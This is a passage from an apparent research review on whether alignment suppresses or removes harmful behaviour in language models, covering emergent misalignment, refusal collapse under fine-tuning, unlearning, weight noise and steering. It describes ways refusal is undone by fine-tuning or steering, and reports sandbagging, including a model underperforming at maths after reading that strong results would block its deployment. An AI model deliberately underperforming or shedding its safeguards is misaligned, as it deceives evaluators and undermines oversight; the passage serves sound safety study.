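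They also measured how much a small step towards the persona would reduce the training error. For insecure code the slope was −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. For secure code it was −0.37, about 70% as steep, yet training on secure code did not move the model towards the persona. The shortcut account therefore doesn't fully explain why one slope leads to misalignment and the other doesn't.

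The contrast between the two methods is also specific to this case. Full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers misaligned. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, LoRA on insecure code had little effect at any rank. So full fine-tuning does not generally protect against misalignment, and the same harmful data can change a model's features differently depending on the training method.

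Comparing base and instruct models could also have tested the strong form directly. If chat tuning had built a surplus pull against the persona, the instruct model should need a larger added push than the base model before it misbehaves. Drake and Eberstadt report conflicting results. In one experiment, adding the persona direction mostly made the base model incoherent, and only a chat-tuned model gave coherent misaligned answers. In another, the base model misbehaved and two chat-tuned models resisted.

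### Restraint or chat style?

The uniform drift along the alignment axis could reflect a loss of restraint or a loss of chat style, and these have different consequences for the push-pull hypothesis. The axis includes everything that differs between the base and instruct models. Some of that is restraint, but much of it must be the habit of answering in a friendly, well-organised chat style. Drake and Eberstadt trained their models on code in a plain-text format with no chat markers, which would weaken the chat style whether or not the code was secure.

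If the axis mostly measures restraint, the models trained on secure code lost restraint and still hardly ever misbehaved. That would be a problem for the strong form, at least on open-ended questions, because weakening the pull released little harmful behavior. If the axis mostly measures chat style, the experiment provides little evidence about any pull, because restraint could be a minor component of the axis that insecure code damaged and secure code did not.

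The axis seems more likely to capture chat style than restraint, since it is hard to see why training on secure code would undo restraint as thoroughly as training on insecure code. To help settle this, researchers could build a narrower axis by contrasting the instruct model's activity on requests it refuses with its activity on similar requests it answers, then measure how far each kind of training moves the model along it.

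The same question applies to the assistant persona feature, since it is most active where the assistant's turn begins. Restoring it may simply bring back the assistant's usual voice, making another character less likely to appear. The format of the conversation seems to affect how often the misaligned character appears. Drake and Eberstadt found 4.8% misaligned answers in the plain format from training, but 2.1% in the model's normal chat format.

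### Persona features up, refusal and empathy down

A control model trained on good advice in the same subject and format removes most of this ambiguity, because both models then keep their chat style. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues used this design in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), testing four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for those trained on good advice.

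They ran both copies on the same 44 prompts and subtracted one set of feature activities from the other. Most of the features that differed had nothing obvious to do with alignment. Among those that did, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models. Features for refusal, responding to a crisis, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell. So the harmful training weakened features that look protective more than training on the subject alone would.

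Steering confirmed that both sets can affect behaviour. Adding 25 of the 126 features that Vetter and colleagues selected made an aligned model misbehave. The strongest, a feature in Gemma 3 27B for prompts that try to turn an assistant evil, produced 62% misaligned answers, more than any of the harmful training had. Random features from the same lists almost never had such an effect. Adding back a single feature that had fallen also repaired models trained on bad medical advice.

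| Model | Feature restored | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Claims to be an assistant | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

This supports the first half of OpenAI's asymmetry in three more models. It doesn't test the second half, because Vetter and colleagues report no attempt to subtract the protective features from an aligned model. The repair is also weak evidence that losing the feature caused the misalignment. A feature for politely expressing uncertainty is unlikely to prevent malice, and restoring it may work by making a different style of answer more likely.

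Persona features can become more active without making a model misaligned. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most activated each of 23 of the harmful features. Many of the pages they found were about villains, domination and abuse. Training a model on the pages for a given feature raised that feature's activity in 21 of the 23 cases, but the models did not become coherently misaligned. Many of their outputs read like web pages instead of answers.

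Another model turned the same material into question-and-answer pairs. After training on these pairs, Gemma 3 27B gave up to 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with 4.0% after training on similar pairs based on random pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful training may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one. If so, both the persona's strength and changes in how the model answers as an assistant matter, which would help explain why restoring assistant features works so well.

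### Losing refusal and gaining malice

Refusal is the most familiar candidate for a pull, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken it too. But refusal and emergent misalignment don't always change together, which suggests that emergent misalignment is not mostly a loss of refusal.

Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They expressed each increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible, so a behaviour that rose from 20% to 36% of answers would score 0.2, or 16 of a possible 80 percentage points. By this measure, misbehaviour rose by an average of 0.22 in two Gemma 3 models, while their refusal rates rose by 2.5 and 3.8 percentage points. In Ministral-3-14B, misbehaviour rose by 0.57 and the refusal rate fell by 6.3 points.

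The refusal figures are averages over very different prompts, so the Gemma models may have refused fewer dangerous requests and more harmless ones. Dangerous content did increase in both, but a general loss of refusal can't explain what happened to them. Susceptibility also varies widely between models. The two newest, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, had average increases of only 0.08 and 0.001, though LoRA leaves much of Qwen3.8-27B's architecture unchanged.

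Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, found separate features for refusal and misalignment. A crosscoder is like an SAE trained on two models at once, with one list of features but a separate vector for each feature in each model. A feature that fine-tuning has altered can stand out because its two vectors differ in length. Two features consistently stood out in versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips.

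Adding the first made even the original aligned model misbehave. Subtracting it from the misaligned model reduced misbehaviour, but the effect was weaker. This asymmetry differs from OpenAI's. An added push that uses several features would explain it, since one feature can cause misbehaviour by itself, but removing it leaves the others in place.

The second feature controlled refusal. Adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Kassem and colleagues selected both features by the lengths of their vectors, which don't show whether the refusal feature became more or less active after the harmful training.

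Subtracting the refusal feature makes the model give harmful answers, but subtracting OpenAI's protective features does not. This may be because researchers tested the refusal feature on harmful requests, which call for harmful answers more than the open-ended questions used for OpenAI's features. The refusal result doesn't show that the feature opposes harmful features, because redirection would have the same effect.

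## How fast suppressed behaviour returns under further training

How quickly harmful behaviour comes back is evidence about what alignment did to it. If tuning leaves a behaviour in the weights, further training should restore it much faster than it could teach the same behaviour to a model that never had it. Psychologists call this effect savings, and the rapid relearning of extinguished fear is an example. If a tuned model needs R training steps and a model that never learned the behaviour needs N,

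savings = 1 − R / N

If a tuned model recovers the suppressed behaviour in 300 training steps and the comparison model takes 3,000, the savings are 90%. Savings should be close to zero if tuning erased the behaviour.

A small R, the number of training steps a suppressed behaviour takes to return, means little without N, the number a model needs to learn that behaviour from scratch. If swearing returns in a hundred steps, for example, a model might also learn to swear from scratch in a hundred steps. Many studies of lost alignment report only R.

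### Wrappers in small models

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, avoided this problem by training small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. One model learned to count particular letters in a string, mostly the letter a. Fine-tuning then taught it to count b, in strings that often contained exactly one more b than a. The model seems to have learned to do this by counting a's as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues called this added step a wrapper. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the model's activity, and deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its ability to count them.

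Deleting neurons adds nothing to a model, so this comes close to a successful release test. But the answer to the new task depended on counting a, so training favoured keeping that computation, whereas a polite reply doesn't depend on composing an insult first.

The researchers also retrained the models to count the letter a. Models that had seen plenty of both a and b in pretraining did well again within 100 to 1,000 steps, roughly 78% to 98% fewer than the 4,500 needed by a control model that had learned to count a different letter. Models that had rarely seen b in pretraining needed about 3,000 steps, only 33% fewer than the control, even though deleting a few neurons was enough to restore the behaviour in these models. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove erasure, because gradient descent can evidently be slow to find a small change that restores the behaviour.

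A second experiment used models that write simple children's stories. Jain and colleagues tuned six of them to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. The control had never seen stories labelled as having twists.

| Share of stories with a twist | At the start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six tuned models | 36% | 73% | 70% | 81% |
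| Average of the two tuned models that started level with the control | 12% | 50% | 75% | 78% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Four of the six models still wrote many twists after tuning, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. It shows clear savings, but their exact size is uncertain because the samples seem small. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories.

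Results from letter counting and plot twists may not carry over to safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, still classes the idea that safety training leaves internal representations largely unchanged as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions.

### Refusal after harmless training

Chat models can lose much of their restraint when trained on harmless data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two chat models on 100 ordinary instructions and answers. They also tested versions that they had first given extra refusal training. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each version answered.

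| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Qwen2.5-7B: before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
| With 256 extra refusal examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% |
| With about 10,000 extra refusal examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% |

Full fine-tuning also damaged the released Llama model's other abilities. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 69% to 55%, where guessing would give 25%. Qwen's score fell only from 74% to 70%, so its results are clearer evidence that refusal can fail while other abilities survive. LoRA did little to weaken refusal with 100 examples, but after 5,000 the released Llama model answered 45% of harmful requests and Qwen answered 9%.

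Springer and colleagues found smaller effects. They rated answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before training and between 1.38 and 1.77 after full fine-tuning on each of three harmless datasets, compared with 4.51 after openly harmful data. With LoRA, two of the three harmless datasets left it at 1.10. Training on 100 maths problems raised the score of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to about 3.5. Harmless training can therefore undo refusal, but the extent depends heavily on the model and the training method.

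Springer and colleagues think the cause is curvature, which can bend unrelated training towards weight directions that strongly affect safe answers. They tested part of this with an overlap score, which measures how far training moved the weights in those directions. The score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. They calculated it from finished models, so it shows where the weights ended up but not whether curvature moved them there.

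Guo and colleagues' results fit the idea that a safe starting direction offers limited protection. They picked the 100 harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those of openly harmful data. After training on these, the three Llama versions still answered 53% to 55% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. With examples picked another way, the rate was 62% to 71%, and one version answered more harmful requests than it did after training on random examples.

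Guo and colleagues think refusal collapses because it becomes more sensitive to changes in the weights. Extra refusal training lowered this sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers. The 100 harmless examples then raised it 11-fold in the last MLP layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. But this rise could equally be a result of the collapse, because their measure depends on the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which shrinks towards zero as refusal becomes certain and grows again as refusal becomes less likely.

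The most useful evidence for the push-pull hypothesis comes from Guo and colleagues, who converted the residual stream after each layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last. After training on harmless data, the scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the scores for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. That looks more like an added push towards answering than a loss of the pull towards refusal. The training data also reward answering, since every example shows an assistant doing as it was asked. Losing refusal this way therefore doesn't test whether suppressed behaviour returns when the circuitry opposing it is removed.

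Activation patching is offered as further evidence. Copying the final layer's activity from the intact model restored 97% of the gap between refusal and compliance words, but a nearly complete recovery was inevitable, as it was with the final-layer subtraction in *D-STEER*.

### Do models spring back towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a general reason for alignment's fragility. They compare a model to springs joined end to end, one for each dataset it has learned from:

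*F* ∝ |*D*ᵢ| × Δᵢ

Here |*D*ᵢ| is the size of a dataset, Δᵢ is how far a disturbance moves the model away from that dataset, and *F* is the same for every spring. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, a disturbance moves the model 10,000 times further from the alignment data than from the pretraining text. The derivation assumes that the model fits all its data at once, with each dataset weighted by its size. In practice, models are trained on one dataset after another, and fine-tuning doesn't normally reuse the pretraining text.

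Ji and colleagues tested whether a model returns to an earlier state of fine-tuning more easily than it moves to a later one. They saved three snapshots of each model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier snapshots to imitate later ones and later ones to imitate earlier ones. Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes substantial (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions use different text, so the earlier snapshots' answers may just have been easier to predict.

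The other experiment tests what they call rebound. They trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The good examples were safe answers in one task and positive film reviews in another. Models with more good training started out better, but their performance fell faster and ended up worse. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

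A faster fall is not surprising, because the better a model behaves, the worse it fits the bad examples and the larger its first updates will be. It is harder to explain why the better-behaved model ends up worse. If both models were only converging on the same level of behaviour, the one that started higher would not drop below the other. But the second round of training rewarded bad behaviour directly, so it can't show that models return to their pretrained state spontaneously.

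*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the rebound prediction as deeper alignment creating a stronger restoring force. Guo and colleagues' models can be used to check this with harmless data, in four comparisons across two models and two sets of instructions. In all four, 256 extra refusal examples left a model less safe after harmless training than the released version, as rebound predicts. But 10,000 examples left it safer than 256 did in all four, contrary to the prediction. *Alignment Pretraining* also counts against a general restoring force, since its models did not return to their pretrained level of alignment after harmless training.

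### Models that never learned the material

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, provides better comparisons. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that relearning time has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how many training steps would indicate that knowledge was removed rather than hidden. Retraining on the removed facts may also just teach them again.

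One study applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B to remove sets of facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years in which various events happened. It then retrained the resulting models on 628 of the facts and tested them on 157 that they had not seen since the unlearning. If the unlearning had erased those 157, retraining on the others could not have brought them back. For knowledge from pretraining, the models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

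The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery because guessing earns some marks. If the original model scored 65% on questions with four options, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of 57%, or about 80% of the original model's margin over guessing. Even after this correction, most of the knowledge had survived. Deeb and Roger warn that facts learned in a separate round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so experiments that plant a behaviour and then remove it could overstate how thoroughly training removes behaviours.

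*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained randomly initialised networks to imitate the outputs of networks that had been through unlearning, so the copies learned the same behaviour without inheriting the weights. It compared the suppressed networks, their distilled copies, and networks whose training data had never included the unwanted material. All were small language or arithmetic models, and the distilled copies had as many training steps as the originals had in pretraining. Distillation made the unlearning harder to reverse.

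Filtering harmful material out of the pretraining data comes closest to producing a large model that never learned it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters.

| How the material was suppressed or left out | Study | Training needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning against plot twists | Jain and colleagues | About 300 steps to reach 75% of stories |
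| No twists in pretraining | Jain and colleagues | About 3,000 steps to reach 81% of stories |
| Unlearning | Deeb and Roger | 628 other facts, for at least 88% of the original accuracy |
| Unlearning, then distillation into a fresh network | *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* | More than the suppressed network needed |
| Filtering of pretraining data | O'Brien and colleagues | Models still resisted after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens |

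The rows use different models and measures, so only comparisons within a study are exact. But the gap between unlearning and filtering is too large for those differences to explain fully. At 100 tokens each, the 628 questions come to about 63,000 tokens, roughly 1/5,000 of what the filtered models withstood. The questions also did not contain the facts that came back.

### Why a quick return fits both opposition and bypass

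These results support the weak form of the push-pull hypothesis but are much weaker evidence for the strong form, as the toy network shows. To make the insult as likely as "Sorry", retraining has to close a gap of 3 between their scores. It can do this by lowering B's activation from 7 to 4 under opposition, raising A's from 0 to 1.5 under bypass, or lowering the score for "Sorry" from 8 to 5 under redirection. Each change is modest and reuses the output vector A got from pretraining, so all three would produce savings.

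One finding from unlearning research does favour bypass. Deeb and Roger note that after one popular unlearning method, linear probes can't reliably read the targeted knowledge from the model's activity, although jailbreaks can still extract it. The knowledge is still in the weights but apparently not active on ordinary prompts. But that method scrambles the model's activity on the unwanted subject, so alignment tuning may well act differently.

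Refusal returns quickly too. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back down to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. If a quick return shows that harmful behaviour survived alignment, it also shows that refusal survived the harmless training that suppressed it. A quick return therefore doesn't show that a behaviour is the model's natural state.

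Researchers could use these experiments to help distinguish opposition from bypass by recording the activity of the harmful features during the first few steps of retraining. Under opposition, the features would be active from the start and the signal opposing them would weaken, whereas under bypass they would start inactive and then switch on.

### Refusal in the first few words

Suppressed behaviour can also return without further training, in contexts that tuning didn't cover. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) showed that safety tuning had changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer far more than those of later tokens. If an answer had already begun to comply with a harmful request, the model often continued it.

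This fits poorly with the strong form, because a pull that grew with the harmful feature would also act halfway through an answer. Refusal that depends on its opening words looks more like redirection, in which tuning changes how the answer starts and the rest follows from that start.

The effect also works in reverse. When Guo and colleagues made the damaged Llama models begin their answers with a refusal such as "I'm sorry", the share of harmful answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version trained on 256 extra refusal examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version trained on 10,000. More safety training seems to have left more safe behaviour beyond the opening words.

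A fine-tuned model can be very likely to open with a refusal and still produce harmful content. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a coding model on harmful examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. It was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal on 32 of them, but still produced harmful content for 22 of those 32.

Several groups have tried to make refusal deeper. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Tian and colleagues describe a related method, Decoupled Refusal Training, which teaches a model to switch to refusing at any point in an answer.

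### Keeping refusal in place during training

Tian and colleagues' own defence, SafeHold, is the strongest evidence here that refusal need not disappear under harmful training. It is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The customer supplies the data, but the company controls the training and adds two safety terms to the loss:

*L* = *L*(customer's data) + 0.6 × *L*(first token) + 1.0 × *L*(whole refusal)

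Both terms use the same eight harmful prompts throughout. The first-token term penalises any change from the original model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. The whole-refusal term trains the model to produce every word of a fixed refusal.

The researchers fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples and tested them on three sets of requests for malicious code.

| Safety terms during harmful training | Average share of harmful requests answered |
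|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| First-token term only | 71.9% |
| First-token term, plus the first token of the refusal | 61.7% |
| Whole-refusal term only | 43.3% |
| Both terms in full (SafeHold) | 23.1% |
| Original models, before harmful training | 52.0% |

Supervising the whole refusal matters a lot, as the work on shallow refusal suggests. With SafeHold, the models even ended up safer than they started, although they were not very safe to begin with and answered about half of the requests. The best of the five rival defences averaged 47.4%.

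The model also answered fewer harmful requests as training went on, 36.3% after one pass through the data and 23.1% after two. SafeHold corrects the model at every step, so it partly serves the same function as continuing inhibitory plasticity in the brain.

The undefended models answered 95% of harmful coding requests but refused 59% of harmless requests on a separate test, compared with 2.7% under SafeHold. It isn't clear why training a model to comply with harmful requests would make it refuse harmless ones, and Tian and colleagues don't explain it.

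The evidence about mechanism is weaker than the evidence about behaviour. In three undefended models, a probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, even though the models answered at least 97% of the harmful requests in one test set. So the models had not lost the information that a request was harmful, but the probe did not measure whether they had an active push to fulfil it.

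Tian and colleagues also tracked neurons that respond to harmful requests. Harmful training lowered the activity of 44% to 55% of them, about what chance would produce. Of the neurons that became less active, 63% to 77% were more active under SafeHold than without it, which the researchers call a rebound. Chance could produce this too. If both kinds of training shifted each neuron's activity randomly and by similar amounts, a neuron whose activity fell in one model would have higher activity in the other 75% of the time.

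SafeHold's safety terms were active during every step of harmful training. Tian and colleagues did not then train the protected models without these terms, so the experiment doesn't measure how long the refusals would last once the company no longer controlled the training.

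## Steering and noise, during and after training

Researchers can also disturb a model directly by adding random numbers to its weights or a chosen vector to its residual stream. If a small group of components suppresses harmful behaviour, random noise might disable that group while the model can still reason and write. Suppression spread across many components should last until the model's other abilities fail too.

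### Random changes to the weights

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They picked a random direction for each layer's weights, scaled it to the size of those weights, and moved the model along it in small steps, up to half that size. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests and searched its answers for stock refusal phrases. The models kept refusing for some distance in every direction, then stopped abruptly. They called the region where refusal held steady the safety basin. Scores on exam questions instead declined gradually from the first step.

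So general ability starts to suffer first, but restraint collapses while the models can still write fluently. Neither simple prediction fits this well, and refusals may drop more suddenly than exam scores because of how the tests are built. Suppose a model refuses 100 blatant requests with margins between 8 and 10, and answers 100 exam questions with margins spread evenly from 0 to 10. If noise cuts every margin by 1, the model loses ten exam answers and no refusals. If it cuts every margin by 7, the model loses 70 exam answers and still no refusals, and a cut of 10 eliminates both. The noise reduces all margins equally, but exam scores decline steadily while refusals all fail between 8 and 10. A sudden drop in refusals therefore isn't evidence that restraint depends on a concentrated pull.

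A search for stock phrases could also misclassify a warning as compliance, but Peng and colleagues found the same basin with other measures of safety. They found a wider basin in a larger model, which makes sense if safe behavior is spread across more neurons there, since independent errors tend to cancel.

Noise can also strengthen restraint. Some jailbreaks that worked on Llama-2 or Vicuna stopped working after slight random changes to the weights, although the Llama-2 test used only six prompts. One version of Vicuna, tested without its usual system prompt, also became more resistant to plain harmful requests. A jailbreak optimised against one exact set of weights may only just succeed, so a small change to them can make it fail. Noise seems to disrupt whatever only just works, whether that is the restraint or a jailbreak.

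Testing a model along random directions in weight space reveals little about how it responds to training. Training on ten harmful examples was enough to move the same kind of model out of its basin. *AsFT* (2025) measured the basin along chosen directions and found it wide along the line from the unaligned model to the aligned one, but narrow along the direction of harmful training. The two directions were nearly at right angles (cosine about 0.0001). If harmful training reversed what alignment had done to the weights, the cosine would be close to −1. The result is mild evidence against the idea that harmful training removes a pull that alignment added, but only mild, because very different changes to the weights can have the same effect on a model's activity.

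### Noise as a test for hidden ability

Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that noise might disrupt the underperformance before destroying the ability. They tested models that hid their ability for three reasons. Some were told to answer wrongly. Others had been fine-tuned to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, was told to do its best, but then came across a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths.

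The team added noise at 100 strengths, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and divided the best score by the score without noise. A ratio of 2 means noise doubled the score.

| Model | Test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | School science | Instructions | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Mistral-7B | Hazardous knowledge | Instructions | 2.48 | 1.05 |
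| Mistral-7B | Hazardous knowledge | Missing password | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Maths | Missing password | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large | Maths | Developer's note | 1.52 | 1.08 |

Across all tests, the ratios ranged from 1.18 to 10.29 for underperforming models and from 1.00 to 1.14 for the others. Taking the best of 500 noisy scores would raise the ratio slightly by luck alone, which may be why the ratios for honest models also exceeded 1.

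The largest ratios overstate how much ability came back. A ratio of 10.29 is possible only if Phi-3-medium scored below 10% when told to fail. Guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%, so noise that only made the model's answers random would more than double its score. The maths problems are better evidence because they offer no options to guess from. According to Tice and colleagues, noise brought out Mistral Large's full performance.

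Here the suppression failed before the ability, as we would expect from a concentrated pull. But a model that reliably avoids the right answer has to work it out first, so underperforming on purpose can take an extra step. That step may fail early only because it relies on more parts of the network. The result also doesn't distinguish opposition from redirection, since noise could disrupt either one and let the right answer through.

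### Vectors with side effects

Adding a random vector to the residual stream has even less effect than randomly changing the weights, because a random vector is typically nearly orthogonal to any given direction. In a stream with 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between the two is typically about 0.014, so a random vector of length 100 changes a harmful feature's score by only about 1.4. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, a model gave misaligned answers 0.9% of the time with a random vector and 0.55% of the time without one.

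A vector chosen for an unrelated purpose can overlap much more with the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) compared vectors for various traits with this direction. Those that pointed away from it, such as one for sycophancy, made jailbreaks more successful, while those that pointed towards it, including some for undesirable traits, made jailbreaks less successful. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering models to be more compliant, or just to write in the JSON data format, also weakened their refusals, though steering for JSON had a smaller effect.

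Liu and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B from English to Chinese by adding a vector for the difference between Chinese and English words to a middle layer. The refusal gap grew at strengths up to 30, but at 50 it was about half its unsteered size. If the vector had only added its overlap with refusal, the gap would have kept growing with strength. Later layers must therefore have responded to the vector differently at different strengths.

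The model begins to switch languages only at a strength of about 30 and switches reliably above 40, so the strengths that protect refusal hardly change the language. But the smaller gap may overstate the danger. Liu and colleagues define the gap with English openings such as "Sorry" and "Sure". If they kept those words for this test, both sets of openings would matter less once the model was writing Chinese, and the gap could shrink even if the model were no more likely to comply.

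### Suppressing harm and boosting refusal separately

*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) combines two kinds of steering, both using SAE features, to make models refuse harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. To suppress harm, it lets the model begin its answer, finds the features that most supported those opening words, and sets them to zero. To boost refusal, it adds activity to a fixed set of features that are more active in written refusals than in ordinary or harmful answers.

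On 900 disguised requests, the pretrained Qwen3.5-4B gave harmful answers 90.3% of the time and refused 3.7% of the time. With both kinds of steering, it gave harmful answers 26.3% of the time and refused 63.7% of the time. Steering random features changed almost nothing.

When Ding and colleagues only suppressed the harmful features, harmful answers became less common, but the model often replaced them with harmless text rather than refusals. When they only boosted the refusal features, the model refused more often but still gave many harmful answers. The two sets of features had no overlap in this model and almost none in a smaller one.

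Researchers can weaken a harmful push without causing a refusal, and promote refusal while leaving much of the push in place. This fits redirection better than opposition, because the refusal features seem to compete with the harmful answer rather than cancel it. However, the selection method partly guarantees this separation, because it penalises any refusal feature that is also active during harmful answers, which is exactly when a true pull would be active. The main experiments also used models that had only been pretrained, so they can't show whether alignment tuning builds such a pull.

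### Steering a model while it trains

Steering a model after training leaves its weights unchanged, but during training the weights can adapt in a way that undermines the purpose of the steering.

Chen and colleagues used this in 2025 with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Their method, preventative steering, adds the vector for a bad trait while the model trains on data that would teach it that trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less toward it. The researchers remove the vector after training.

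Drake and Eberstadt tried the opposite, steering a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model away from the misaligned persona throughout its training on bad medical advice. After training, they removed the steering vector and asked the usual open-ended questions. Averaged over three training runs, 49.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with 24.2% when the model was trained without steering. The increase was between 23 and 27 percentage points in each run.

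A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the model fits the bad medical advice best when the persona's score is 5, and that score is the sum of contributions from the weights and the steering vector. Training adjusts the weights until the sum is 5.

| Steering during training | What the vector supplies | What the weights learn to supply | Total during training | Score after the vector is gone |
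|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Towards the persona | +5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Away from the persona | −4 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| In an unrelated direction | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the researchers use a steering vector to subtract 4 from the persona's score during training, the model fits its training examples less well. Gradient descent reduces that error by changing the weights until they add 4 back. The two changes cancel while the vector is in place, so the persona looks no stronger than usual. When the researchers remove the vector, the added 4 remains and the persona is stronger than usual.

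The effect also grew with steering strength, as the sum predicts. In one training run, misaligned answers rose from 24.0% with no steering to 37.8% at the lower strength and 51.2% at the higher one. With random vectors of the same length as the stronger vector, the rate was 15.5% to 19.4% across the three runs.

Removing the vector is much like a release test, and it shows that training can build a strong push behind a pull. But this pull came from outside the network, so training could not weaken it, and the training data rewarded bad answers. Alignment tuning rewards good answers, so it does not favor a stronger push.

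An experiment closer to the push-pull hypothesis would steer a model *towards* the harmful persona while tuning it to behave well. The weights would have to offset the steering, so the model might be more restrained than usual once the steering vector was removed. If researchers could locate and remove that extra restraint, they would learn what counterbalancing looks like in a case where they knew training had produced it.

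### Other explanations for the rebound

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the weights compensated by over-recruiting the persona. They infer this from the models' answers, which other changes could also have produced.

Training could have changed the weights in a way that weakened an existing pull against the persona instead of strengthening the push toward it. In the toy sum, the extra 4 could come from raising the push by 4 or lowering the pull by 4. Distinguishing these would require adding up the push and the pull separately, before and after training.

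Training could also have taught the model to give bad advice by strengthening other harmful features while the persona was suppressed. Once the vector was removed, the persona and these features would all have been active, making the model worse than usual. Researchers could test this by removing the persona direction from the finished model. If most of the misalignment disappeared, the persona would be responsible; otherwise, the model must have learned to rely on other features.

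The random vectors are a fairly weak control. A random vector hardly affects how well the model fits medical advice, so the weights have little to compensate for. The persona vector might capture tone or style as well as malice, so a vector for a style, such as a confident tone, would be a stronger test of whether the rebound depends on the persona itself.

The random controls also don't quite fit the toy sum, which predicts they would match the unsteered model. They gave fewer misaligned answers (15.5% compared with 24.0% in one run), so training with an added vector, or removing it afterwards, may reduce misalignment in some general way. If so, the comparison with unsteered models understates the effect of the persona vector.

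Drake and Eberstadt also steered a model towards the persona while it trained on insecure code, and saw no more misalignment than with random vectors. They take this as evidence that steering along one direction can't install the persona. But the toy sum predicts the same result, because the vector leaves the weights with less to learn. The experiment also had little chance of showing a difference, because the 7-billion-parameter model hardly picks up the persona from insecure code.

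A prompt can work much like preventative steering. Inoculation prompting uses training prompts that openly ask for the bad behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt relabelled insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested, and misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero. The model also learned less of the narrow habit of writing insecure code, which fell from about 28% to 10% of its code.

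### Removing a direction instead of subtracting from it

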